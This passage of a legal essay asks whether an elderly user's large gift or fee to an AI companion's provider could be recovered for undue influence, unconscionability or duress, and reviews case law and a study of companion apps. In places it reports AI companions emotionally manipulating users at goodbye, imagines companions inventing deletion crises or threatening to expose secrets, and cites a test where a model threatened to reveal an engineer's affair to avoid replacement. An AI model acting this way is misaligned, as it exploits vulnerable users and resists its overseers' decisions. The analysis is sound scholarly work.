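Osborn's lawyer argued that a recipient who had done nothing sinister should be able to keep the gift. Sir Martin Nourse replied that this would be no answer even if it were true, because the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, to prevent people from abusing such relationships, and need not find that anyone did. (He also thought her conduct less innocent than her lawyer claimed, since she had hidden the gift from Pritler's family.)

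This rule can seem harsh. Pritler had a sensible reason for his gift and may have died happy about it. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Ward was also rather quick to call the gift irrational, since a lonely man might reasonably value company more than money. The defence of the rule is that influence of this kind usually leaves no evidence. If donors or their families had to prove abuse, few would succeed, whereas a recipient can easily protect herself by making sure the donor sees somebody independent first.

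### The retired teacher's gift

To raise the presumption, the teacher would first have to show that she trusted the companion. Two years of daily conversations wouldn't prove this, since she might have used it only for crosswords and jokes. Her case would be much stronger if she had asked for its advice on her savings and usually followed it, or if she had come to depend on it for company. The provider could reply that a chatbot is not a financial adviser. Osborn wasn't one either, but she conceded that the relationship was one of trust, so *Hammond* is of little help in predicting how a court would decide a case where trust is disputed.

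The £250,000 gift clearly needs explaining, although the teacher still has £150,000 and is better off than Pritler was. The provider could say that she gave it out of love for the companion or concern for digital minds, and that people leave comparable sums to animal sanctuaries. It is unclear whether these are "ordinary motives". The test compares her with ordinary people, so unusual moral views tend to look suspicious. A donor who agrees with Shulman and Bostrom may find this unfair, but the presumption doesn't stop her from giving. It matters only if she or her estate later wants the money back, and the provider can prepare by keeping evidence that she decided freely.

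The teacher chose the sum herself, so unlike Pritler, she knew the size of her gift. But the recipient has to show that the donor also understood the gift's effect. The teacher may have believed that the money would belong to the companion or guarantee its survival. If nobody corrected her, the provider would have trouble proving that she gave the gift informed thought.

What the companion said also matters. The House of Lords warned judges not to treat a husband's natural optimism about his business as misconduct, but took inaccurate explanations of a transaction more seriously. By analogy, a companion that tells the teacher she means everything to it is exaggerating in a way people expect from someone affectionate, but one that says her payment will keep it alive forever is misdescribing the gift.

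The teacher would therefore have a good claim against a human friend in the companion's position if she had come to rely on the companion's guidance and had no independent advice. The provider's best argument is that she trusted the companion and not the provider itself.

### Whose influence was it?

An AI system is not a legal person, so the law cannot treat it as a defendant who abused someone's trust. The closest precedent is *Lyon v Home*. Mrs Lyon loved and trusted her dead husband, who could neither own property nor appear in court. She gave Home money because of messages that seemed to come from her husband but that Home controlled. Similarly, the teacher loves and trusts a companion that can't own anything, and the provider controls the companion and receives her money. Home could not avoid responsibility by attributing the influence to the spirit, and the same should be true of a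 provider that attributes it to the companion.

But the analogy has several weaknesses. Home sat in the room with Mrs Lyon, knew that she was rich and, on any sceptical view, made up the messages himself to get her money. A provider may have millions of users, and perhaps none of its staff has read the teacher's conversations. The companion's replies come from a model whose training the provider arranged, but no employee wrote them. Mrs Lyon also grew attached to Home, whom she adopted, while the teacher may feel nothing for the company or even dislike it.

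The companion also exists, whether or not it has an inner life. Mrs Lyon's money could do nothing for her husband, but the teacher's can pay for the servers the companion runs on, and a provider that spends it that way is giving her something she wanted. The teacher also had two years to reflect, whereas Mrs Lyon parted with £24,000 within days.

A court might still treat what the companion says as the provider's own words. A Canadian tribunal did so in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after an airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected what it saw as the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate him. The decision doesn't bind English courts, and it concerned false information about the company's own fares rather than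 an emotional bond. But the principle is sensible, because otherwise a company that profits from automated conversations would be less accountable than one that employs people to hold them.

Suppose a company employed a man named Daniel to telephone the teacher every evening as a friend, and she then gave the company £250,000. Nobody would accept the defence that she trusted Daniel and not his employer. The provider's position is similar if it chose the companion's manner, sold access to it, and knew that users became attached. The comparison is weaker if the teacher shaped the companion herself by writing its personality into a general-purpose assistant, as Joe Alary did with AImee. The provider then supplied the model but did much less to create the relationship.

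### If the provider never intended it

A provider could accept responsibility for its companion's words and still say that it never meant to influence anyone's gifts. Perhaps it trained the model to be warm and helpful and did not expect the teacher's generosity. Whether this is a defence depends on the purpose of the undue influence doctrine, which has long been disputed.

Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1995) that courts set aside a gift for undue influence because the donor's judgement was too dependent on someone else, even if that person did nothing wrong. Rick Bigwood replied in *Undue Influence: 'Impaired Consent' or 'Wicked Exploitation'?* (1996) that they do so because the stronger party exploited the relationship or failed to guard against exploiting it.

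Judges have supported both sides. Sir Martin Nourse's statement that no wrongful act is necessary favours Birks and Chin. So does *Allcard*, in which Lord Justice Bowen applied the rule to anyone who "exercises or enjoys" a dominant religious influence, because a person can enjoy influence without having sought it. But Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge* that undue influence connotes impropriety and means that someone has misused influence.

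On Birks and Chin's view, the company should return the gift if two years of conversation have left the teacher unable to judge it independently, even if the company did nothing wrong. Bigwood would require her to identify something the company did or failed to do. That might not be difficult, because accepting five-eighths of a user's savings without asking whether she has taken advice looks exploitative, even if the attachment arose by accident.

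Birks and Chin's view seems to suit AI companions better, because a company can gain from a bond that nobody there planned. But if an innocent recipient can lose the money years later, honest providers and charities will find it risky to accept large gifts from anyone who uses an AI, including people who thought hard about the gift. The requirement that a gift call for explanation reduces this risk, because it excludes a £20 subscription or a modest donation.

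If the court requires intention or knowledge, it has to decide whose. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two computer programs had made at absurd prices. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the software. This works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but the developers of a language model don't write its replies and may have no thoughts about them. The Australian scholar Elise Bant has suggested that judges infer a company's intentions from the systems it chooses to run. If the provider evaluated its staff by how much users donated, or kept a model in service after learning that it pressed lonely people for money, a judge could treat the influence as deliberate without finding an employee who planned it.

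### When someone else gets the money

The companion might instead persuade the teacher to give £250,000 to an AI welfare foundation that has no connection with the provider. The foundation didn't influence her, but a person who receives a gift through someone else's undue influence normally has to return it, even if he didn't know about the influence. Wright applied this rule in *Morley v Loughnan* to Loughnan's two brothers, each of whom had received £10,000 of Morley's money.

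A recipient who knew about the relationship is in an even weaker position. O'Grady, in *Hart and another v Burbidge and others*, describes a case in which a woman unduly influenced her mother and shared the benefits equally with her husband. He knew about her influence, and the court held him liable to restore the estate to the same extent as she was.

This rule might let the teacher avoid the question of attribution. She could argue that the provider can't keep money obtained through the companion's influence, even if that influence was not the provider's, because the provider gave nothing in return. But in the decided cases a human had influenced the donor, so a court would have to accept that software can exert undue influence although it can't commit a legal wrong. It could do so fairly easily on Birks and Chin's view, which looks at the donor's dependence, but hardly at all on Bigwood's.

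The foundation would also have an argument that the provider lacks. According to the House of Lords, the typical abuse is that a trusted person puts his own interests first. If neither the companion nor its provider gained from the gift, the companion's advice looks less like a betrayal and more like that of a friend who cares about a cause. The foundation might also not have to repay what it spent in good faith before it heard of any complaint.

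The law gives more protection to people who paid for what they received. A company that sold the provider electricity can keep the payment. The wives in *Etridge* had to show more than their husbands' misconduct, because the banks had lent money in return for the mortgages. A bank could lose its security only if it knew of the misconduct or had reason to be on its guard and failed to take reasonable steps. A bank has such a reason whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts. As Hill notes in *Undue Influence* (2025), the Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. It held that a bank should also be on its guard if more than a trivial part of a couple's joint loan goes to pay the debts of only one of them. If the teacher had borrowed against her house to pay for the companion, by herself and without explaining why, these rules would not help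 her much, and the lender would probably keep its mortgage.

The easiest case is when a human uses the companion as a tool. Suppose the teacher's nephew sets it up on her tablet and secretly instructs it to praise him and suggest that he needs a new house. She then gives him £250,000. The analogy with *Lyon v Home* is nearly perfect. One person writes the messages, hides behind the voice she trusts and takes the money, so a court would not need to ask what an AI can intend.

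### Gifts by will

If the teacher leaves £250,000 to the provider in her will, English law is much more favourable to the provider. Since *Parfitt v Lawless* (1872), where a woman had left the residue of her estate to a priest who lived in her household, courts have refused to presume undue influence over a will. The teacher's son would have to prove that somebody coerced her. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) explains that coercion means pressure that overpowered her mind without convincing her that she wanted to make the gift.

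Persuasion is allowed. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), the judge told the jury that a person may appeal to a testator's affection, gratitude for past services or pity for someone's future poverty. It would therefore probably be legitimate for a companion to remind the teacher every night of all that it had done for her. The judge did not allow pressure that overpowers a testator's wishes without convincing their judgement.

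How much pressure this takes depends on the person. In *Wingrove v Wingrove* (1885), another judge told a jury that someone in the last days of life may be so weak that mere talking could tire them into agreeing to anything for the sake of quiet. An AI companion can talk for as long as its user leaves it running, so one that kept raising the subject of a gift with a dying woman could be coercive without threatening her. She could switch it off, but perhaps not if she was very ill or relied on it to call her nurse.

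In *Re Edwards* (2007), the court held that a will can also fail if someone turned the testator against a natural heir by making claims while knowing they were false or not caring whether they were true. Suppose the companion tells the teacher that her son only calls because he wants her house, and she cuts him out of her will. To challenge the will under this rule, the son would have to show that somebody was dishonest or reckless. A language model may produce such a remark because it fits the conversation, which is close to what Klenk means by a careless manipulator. No court has decided whether that counts as recklessness.

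There are decent reasons to treat wills and lifetime gifts differently. A lifetime gift can leave the donor poor, while a will takes nothing from her while she is alive, and she can change it until she dies. People also usually leave money to those they trust most, so a presumption based on trust would make the most natural wills suspect. But the donor's death removes the best witness. A son who didn't know his mother talked to a companion would have to prove what happened in thousands of private conversations.

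### The proposed reform

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, thinks it is too hard to challenge a will for undue influence. The influence usually happens in private, and judges faced with circumstantial evidence tend to conclude that the testator was legitimately persuaded. In its *Recommendations to modernise wills law to promote testamentary freedom*, the Commission proposes that a court should be able to infer undue influence if the evidence provides reasonable grounds to suspect it.

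*Modernising wills* (2025), an article by the London law firm Macfarlanes, explains that letting courts infer undue influence would shift the evidential burden to the person defending the will. *Coercive control*, from Today's Wills and Probate, notes that the court could take account of how the alleged influencer behaved. The change would be weaker than the rule for lifetime gifts, because a court could draw the inference but would not have to.

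For a bequest to a chatbot's provider, much would depend on what counts as a reasonable ground for suspicion. It should not be enough that the testator loved the chatbot or had unusual views about AI, since a rule meant to protect vulnerable people could then be used to override the wishes of eccentric people. It would be more suspicious if the chatbot had first proposed the bequest, drafted the clause and discouraged her from showing it to a solicitor. The provider would probably hold the transcripts and could use them to answer the suspicion, so it is fairer to expect an explanation from the provider than from a neighbour who was left a bequest and has no records.

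The proposal is not law. Under its agreement with the Commission, the government should have responded in full by May 16, 2026. The National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026) reported in late September that the government had published only a one-page statement, on the day the Commission's report came out. On October 29, the chair of the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee wrote to the minister to ask why. The government had still not responded in full by mid-November, according to Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026).

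### California's four factors

Section 15610.70 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. The section is part of a law against the abuse of dependent adults and people aged 65 or over, but Californian courts also use it in disputes about wills. The court must consider four factors, which the table applies to the teacher as if she lived in California.

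| Factor | What the statute mentions | The teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Her vulnerability | Age, illness, emotional distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | She is 71 and may be lonely; the provider's records might show this |
| The influencer's apparent authority | Family member, carer, spiritual adviser, expert | A companion may seem like a partner and an expert at once |
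| The influencer's tactics | Control of information or contact with others, affection, intimidation, haste, secrecy | The transcripts would show what it said and whether it hurried her |
| Fairness of the result | Economic consequences, departure from earlier intentions, value received, length and nature of the relationship | She lost most of her savings for a cause that she used to find laughable |

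An unfair result isn't enough to prove undue influence. The definition also requires an influencer, so the teacher would again have to connect the companion to the provider, though the wider law on financial abuse applies to companies as well as people. The influencer need not have known that she was vulnerable if it should have known. That helps her because a provider whose system has stored two years of her worries would struggle to claim that it couldn't have found out.

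The Californian statute is a better guide than *Etridge* to the evidence a court would need, because it names particular tactics, including the use of affection. English judges accept an appeal to affection as a legitimate way to obtain a legacy, and between a mother and daughter it usually is. Such an appeal is more troubling from a digital companion if a company has adjusted how much affection the companion shows and benefits from what the user does in return. But the statute still requires excessive persuasion that overcame the donor's free will, so it would probably not cover a lonely woman who simply loved her companion and decided to support it.

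## When do unconscionability and duress undo a transfer?

A judge might reject the retired teacher's claim of undue influence because she trusted her companion but never its provider. She could still recover her money for unconscionability or duress, neither of which requires a relationship of trust. Unconscionability applies when the recipient exploited the donor's serious weakness or, in American law, imposed grossly unfair terms. It can cover a lonely user who pays an absurd price to keep her companion, even if nobody threatened her. Duress applies when the recipient obtained the money by an illegitimate threat, even if the donor is rich, healthy and well advised. Either doctrine would again apply to an AI only by analogy.

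### The solicitor who bought a house

The leading case on love and unconscionability is the Australian case *Louth v Diprose*. According to the judgment extracts published by Australian Contract Law, Louis Diprose, a solicitor in Tasmania, met Carol Louth at a party in 1981, when her marriage and his second were ending. They slept together twice in the first year and never again. She refused to marry him and moved to Adelaide. He followed her there, wrote her love poems, gave her jewellery and a washing machine, and paid some of her bills.

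Louth was renting a house cheaply from her sister's husband. In 1984, after he and her sister separated, he suggested she might pay more rent or put her name on a housing list, because she couldn't assume she would live there forever. She told Diprose that she was under pressure to leave and would kill herself if she had to. In May 1985 Diprose bought the house for $58,000 and, because she insisted, had it put in her name. They quarrelled in 1988, and he asked for the house and sued when she refused.

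Diprose won at trial, and the High Court of Australia upheld the decision in 1992 by six judges to one. Justice Brennan said that a court ordinarily sets aside a gift on this ground when three things come together:

1. The relationship puts the donor at a special disadvantage, and the recipient knows it.
2. The recipient exploits that disadvantage.
3. The donor therefore can't make a worthwhile judgement about his own best interests.

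The judges required more than love alone. Justice Deane said that Diprose's disadvantage also came from a false "atmosphere of crisis", in which he believed that Louth faced eviction and suicide unless he paid. Nobody was forcing Louth out, and she had largely created the crisis herself.

The judges also differed over the burden of proof. Deane thought that once a donor's disadvantage was evident to the recipient, the recipient had to show that the transaction was fair, just and reasonable. Brennan left the burden on the donor throughout, though he thought slight evidence of exploitation might be enough if the gift was large.

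Justice Toohey dissented. He pointed out that Louth had never pretended to love Diprose, that buying the house was Diprose's idea, and that Diprose took plenty of time over it and, as a solicitor, knew what putting a house in someone's name meant. Toohey accepted that Diprose was emotionally involved with Louth, but did not think it followed that he was emotionally dependent on her in any legally relevant sense. He also thought the evidence did not support the finding that Louth had dishonestly invented a crisis.

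Later critics have tended to sympathise with Louth. Lisa Sarmas argued in *Storytelling and the Law* (1994) that the judges had cast the parties as a lovesick man and a scheming woman, a familiar tale. The same facts could also describe a professional man who pursued a poor single mother after she had said no, and who went to court to take her home when she wouldn't give him what he wanted. The criticism has some force, because the result depended heavily on the trial judge's impression of two witnesses. He found Louth calculating, and most of the High Court saw no reason to interfere with that finding.

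A court considering the teacher's gift would depend less on such impressions if it had the transcripts. It could check whether the companion invented an emergency, as the majority believed Louth had, or was as open with her as Toohey believed Louth had been with Diprose. *Louth v Diprose* would be a close precedent if the companion told her that the provider was about to close it down when the provider had no such plan. If the companion only thanked her for her kindness, Toohey's reasoning would fit better.

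### A weakness that grows with use

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that users of companion chatbots can develop "emergent vulnerabilities" through continued interaction. Nobody could have fully specified these vulnerabilities at the start, which the paper argues is a problem for laws that protect fixed categories of vulnerable people.

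Australian unconscionability seems to avoid this problem. Deane said that nobody could list every kind of special disadvantage, but that they all leave one party at a serious disadvantage in relation to the other. Diprose was a practising lawyer, and he was vulnerable only to Louth. The teacher might likewise manage her pension sensibly and bargain hard with her builder, yet be unable to judge a request from her companion. Brennan's test can cover that kind of weakness.

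English law is narrower. Lord Hodge summarised it in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case mainly about duress. The weaker party must be at a serious disadvantage through "poverty, or ignorance, or lack of advice or otherwise", the stronger party must exploit this in a morally culpable way, and the transaction must be oppressive, not just unwise. A woman with £400,000 is not poor, but she had no independent advice, and Lord Burrows, in the same case, included emotional strain among the weaknesses that English courts have recognised.

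Most English cases on unconscionability concern bargains, but the doctrine can apply to gifts too. Solicitors Journal's *Howell Evans v David Rees Lloyd* describes a dispute over land that a retired man gave to a family called Lloyd. The claimants argued that the gifts were unconscionable. Australian law is more settled. *Wilton v Farnworth* (1948) concerned a man of weak intellect who didn't understand what he was signing away. The High Court of Australia held that a court will set aside a substantial gift in any circumstances that make it unconscionable for the recipient to keep it.

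### What the provider has to know

Louth manufactured a crisis, but a provider might simply accept the teacher's money. Even that can be unconscionable. In the High Court of Australia's *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), an elderly farmer sold land to his nephew and then released him from most of the price, an arrangement the farmer had proposed himself. The court held, by three judges to two, that it was unconscionable for the nephew to keep the full benefit, because the farmer depended on him emotionally and the arrangement was improvident.

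But the nephew knew his uncle well, whereas a provider may never have heard of the teacher. An Australian case about a comparable business, a casino, would help a provider. Harry Kakavas, a compulsive gambler, lost $20.5 million at a Melbourne casino and sued to recover it. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), the High Court rejected his claim. He had to show that the casino actually knew about his disadvantage or had deliberately ignored the obvious, not just that it ought to have known. He had also negotiated good terms for himself and could stay away when he wanted to.

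The teacher could answer with *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022). Lenders made a ruinous loan to an unemployed man who had no prospect of repaying it. They had set up their business to rely on certificates from a lawyer and an accountant instead of asking questions themselves. The High Court held that they had acted unconscionably, because they could not rely on ignorance they had deliberately arranged. A provider that stored two years of the teacher's conversations, and used software to find its most attached users and ask them for money, would have a weak defence if it claimed that no employee had read the conversations.

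It would help a provider if the giver had independent advice, but that isn't a complete defence. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a rich man told his fiancée, who had moved to Australia to marry him, that the wedding was off unless she signed an agreement about their property. She signed against her lawyer's advice, and the High Court set the agreement aside because she felt she had no choice. A solicitor could likewise tell the teacher that her gift was foolish without giving her any way to keep the companion if she refused to make it.

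Courts still regularly apply these principles. Mondaq's *Elder wealth transfers and the court's watchful eye* describes a 2025 New South Wales case in which the judge relied on *Thorne v Kennedy*. The 2025 case concerned a man who had become a relative's main carer and gained signing rights over her new bank account shortly before the family home sold for $4.3 million.

### A fee to preserve a companion

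American courts usually look for both an unfair process and unfair terms when deciding whether a contract is unconscionable. The classic statement of this test comes from *Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). Ora Lee Williams, who lived on public assistance, had bought household goods on credit from a shop in Washington for years. A small-print clause spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so that she owned nothing until she had paid for all of it. When she missed payments on a stereo, the shop tried to take back the earlier purchases too. The appeal court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one side together with terms that unreasonably favour the other, and sent the case back for the lower court to apply that test.

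Lawyers call the first half procedural unconscionability and the second half substantive. Many states require both, but on a sliding scale, so moderately bad terms can be enough if the process was very unfair.

Suppose a Californian provider charges $20 a month for a companion that costs it $8 a month to run. It then tells its most attached users that it will retire their companions in 72 hours unless they pay a "preservation fee" of $5,000. Its terms of service let it end the service at any time without a refund.

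The process looks unfair because the users can't negotiate, the deadline leaves no time to get advice, and the company has picked out the people least able to refuse. The terms look worse, because the $5,000 does not buy a promise that the companion will keep running. If the company retires it a month later, the user has no claim under the contract.

The company would reply that a companion is a luxury and that sellers may charge whatever buyers will pay. Courts hesitate to rule on price alone, but in *Jones v Star Credit* (1969), a New York judge found it unconscionable to charge a couple on welfare $900, plus heavy credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. A freezer seller also has competitors, whereas nobody else can sell a user the companion she has talked to for two years. If she could download its memories and set it up elsewhere, she would have a meaningful choice, and the company's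 defence would be much stronger.

This American doctrine is a rule about contracts, so it would apply to the preservation fee but hardly to the teacher's gift. It also works best as a defence. The judge in the freezer case let the buyers stop paying but did not order the seller to refund what they had already paid. A user who paid $5,000 upfront would probably need another ground to get it back, such as undue influence, misrepresentation or duress.

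### When pressure becomes duress

In *Times Travel*, the UK Supreme Court confirmed what a person who claims duress has to prove. The other party must have made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure, and this must have caused her to agree. If the pressure was economic, she must also have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. This requirement does not seem to apply to other forms of duress. Lord Burrows accepted that duress can undo payments made outside a contract, so it could also undo a gift.

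A threat to do something unlawful is usually illegitimate, but it is harder to tell when a threat to do something lawful is illegitimate. A provider's threat to close its own product would probably be lawful, because companies are generally free to do so.

Times Travel was a small travel agent that sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Pakistan International Airline Corporation was the only company flying the route. Travel agents had begun to claim unpaid commission from the airline. In September 2012 it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. It then offered a new contract under which Times Travel would give up its claims, and refused to let a Times Travel director take away a draft to show a lawyer. Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have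 gone out of business.

It lost, although everyone agreed that the pressure had caused it to sign and that it had no reasonable alternative. The airline was entitled to do everything it had threatened to do. Lord Hodge, with three of the other four judges agreeing, said that English courts had found duress by lawful threats in only two situations. In the first, somebody uses knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative to obtain a benefit. For example, in a 1937 case, a lender hinted that it would prosecute a man for forgery, and his brother signed a guarantee for fear that the news would kill their sick father. In the second, somebody who already faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position and make him drop it. Lord Hodge thought that courts could add to these categories, but he urged caution in doing so, especially in business negotiations.

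Lord Burrows reached the same result using a different test. He would treat a threat as illegitimate if the person making it had deliberately created or increased the victim's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith, meaning without genuinely believing that it was owed. The airline's demand was not in bad faith, because it believed, wrongly, that it did not owe most of the commission. The part of the test about creating vulnerability fits the teacher's provider well, but the bad-faith part doesn't, because the provider would not claim that she owed it £250,000.

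American law may be more generous. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by lawyers and scholars, treats threats of crime, criminal prosecution or breach of the duty of good faith under a contract as improper. If the resulting exchange is unfair, a threat is also improper when carrying it out would hurt the victim without significantly benefiting the person who made it. A threat to delete a few megabytes of somebody's chat history, which costs almost nothing to store, could meet that description.

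### Threats, offers and pleas

All of this assumes that the provider made a threat. To threaten someone is to propose making her worse off if she refuses, and to make her an offer is to propose making her better off if she accepts. To tell the two apart, we need what philosophers call a baseline, the situation with which we compare the outcome. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the example of a robber who demands a passer-by's money. The passer-by is worse off after the demand whether the baseline is what she expects, what she wants or what she has a right to. By contrast, the owner of a first edition that you badly want can set a high price for it without coercing you.

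A companion falls somewhere between the wallet and the book. Suppose the teacher has paid £15 a month for two years, and the provider announces that it will delete the companion unless she starts paying £500.

In his 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. In one example, a dealer who regularly sells an addict drugs for $20 refuses one day to supply them unless the addict beats somebody up. Nozick regards this as a threat to withhold the drugs, because the addict could normally expect to buy them. The same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. The teacher could normally expect to keep her companion for £15, so by this standard the provider has threatened her.

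Harry Frankfurt objected that this baseline is unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, explains his point with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is roughly to ask what would happen without the proposer's contribution. Without the provider there would be no companion, so on this view a £500 fee is an expensive offer.

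Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than she has a right to be. A swimmer who demands £10,000 to save a drowning man is making a threat if he already had a duty to save him. If he had no such duty, he is making an offer, though an objectionable one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that more than one baseline can be useful, depending on what is at issue.

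The best starting point for a court is what the donor has a right to, since otherwise every price rise would be a threat. This also fits *Times Travel*, where the agent could expect its 300 tickets but had no right to them. But the provider writes the terms of service, so it can largely decide what its users have a right to. A judge who finds this unsatisfactory could look at what the provider led the teacher to expect. If it advertised the companion as always being there for her, her two years of relying on that assurance would be a reason to treat the deletion as a threat, even if clause 14 allowed it.

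A plea, such as "please don't go," differs from threats and offers because it proposes nothing and only appeals to the listener's feelings. Pleas can still be manipulative, and there is some evidence of how often companion apps use them.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of two sets from newer companions. The longer a conversation had gone on, the more likely people were to say goodbye. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

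The researchers then tested six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two researchers independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the average to about 31%.

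These rates don't show that the companies planned the tactics, which De Freitas and colleagues say could have come from optimising the models, from developers' instructions or from unplanned side effects of training. On three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters. Users write many of the characters on such platforms, so some possessive replies may have come from characters written to be possessive. But the replies came after only four exchanges, so they weren't a response to a long relationship.

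Three experiments on American adults then measured the effects of such replies. The paper reports 3,300 participants in total, though its final samples add up to 3,458. In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in an imaginary exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

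| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent after goodbye | Extra time in the chat (seconds) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
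| Protests that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Exists only for the user and needs them | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(The apps used one further tactic, ignoring the goodbye, in 3.2% of manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics.)

De Freitas and colleagues report that the manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages people sent when Jessie hinted that it had more to say. Time spent rose less, from about 16 seconds to a little over a minute and a half.

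The researchers also asked people how the reply had made them feel, to find out why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages under all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a short, annoyed reply and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot.

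The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the unfinished hint with a neutral goodbye after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both, so it seems to work without much of a bond, though nobody has tested it after two years.

These experiments measured prolonged chats, not payments. A participant who typed three more messages out of curiosity lost about a minute, and nothing suggests that she would have paid to hear what Jessie had to say. The experiments also don't show duress, because a large button let participants end the conversation at any time.

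They are more useful as evidence about exploitation. The unfinished hint kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others. So a lack of complaints from users would not show that a provider had treated them fairly. The plea that Jessie needed the user was the least effective of the five and made people much more inclined to quit. That is mildly reassuring, though people may be less put off by neediness in a companion they love than in one they have known for 15 minutes.

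### Three messages to the teacher

Suppose that before the teacher paid £250,000, her companion sent her one of three messages.

**"I will miss you"** is a plea. It doesn't propose to do anything to her, so it isn't duress on any baseline, and it would be odd to let her recover a fortune because a chatbot said something affectionate. It could still matter to a claim of unconscionability. If the provider knew she was desperately lonely and had the companion say this every night beside a donation button, the message would be evidence that the provider was exploiting her weakness.

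**"I will publish your secrets."** This is a threat on every baseline. The teacher expects the companion to keep her confidences, has a right to that, and would be better off if it had never contacted her. It makes no difference whether the secrets are true. In English law, demanding money with menaces is blackmail unless the person making the demand believes that it is reasonable and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. Lord Burrows gave threatening to disclose true information to someone's family as a classic example. The teacher would have to show that the threat caused her to pay, but probably not that she had no reasonable alternative, since the pressure is on her reputation and feelings.

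An empty threat can also cause a payment, so it wouldn't help the provider to show that the companion had no means of publishing anything. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model similarly often threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair when it learned that he was about to replace it. The testers had built the scenario to leave the model few other options. If no one at the company intended a companion to make such a threat, the provider would dispute that the threat was its own. But once the provider learned how it got the money, it would have no decent reason to keep it.

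The message "I will be deleted unless you pay" could be a lie, a threat, an offer or a plea, depending on the facts. If nobody plans to delete the companion, the crisis is manufactured, as in *Louth v Diprose*, and the teacher would have a good claim for either unconscionable conduct or misrepresentation.

If the message is true, it matters who controls the deletion. If another company owns the underlying model and is retiring it, or the provider is running out of money, the message is a warning combined with a plea, like a theatre's appeal to its audience when it faces closure. Hiding the danger from her would treat her worse. She would still need to know whether £250,000 could save the companion and for how long, because an appeal that exaggerates what the money can do is misleading even if the danger is real.

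If the provider has decided on the deletion, the companion's "I" makes the provider's demand sound like a plea from the victim. The company that will receive the money is also the one that will carry out the deletion. Someone who believes that the companion has interests of its own will feel the threat especially strongly, because to her the provider is threatening to kill a friend, but the law at present would treat it as a company proposing to delete its own data.

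Her legal position then depends on what the provider had promised. If she had bought a lifetime subscription that guaranteed the service, the provider would be threatening to break a contract. She could in theory refuse and sue, but a court could not restore a companion whose files no longer existed, so she would have a strong argument that suing was not a reasonable alternative. If she paid by the month and the provider could end the service at any time, its position would be much like the airline's in *Times Travel*, and a duress claim under English law would probably fail.

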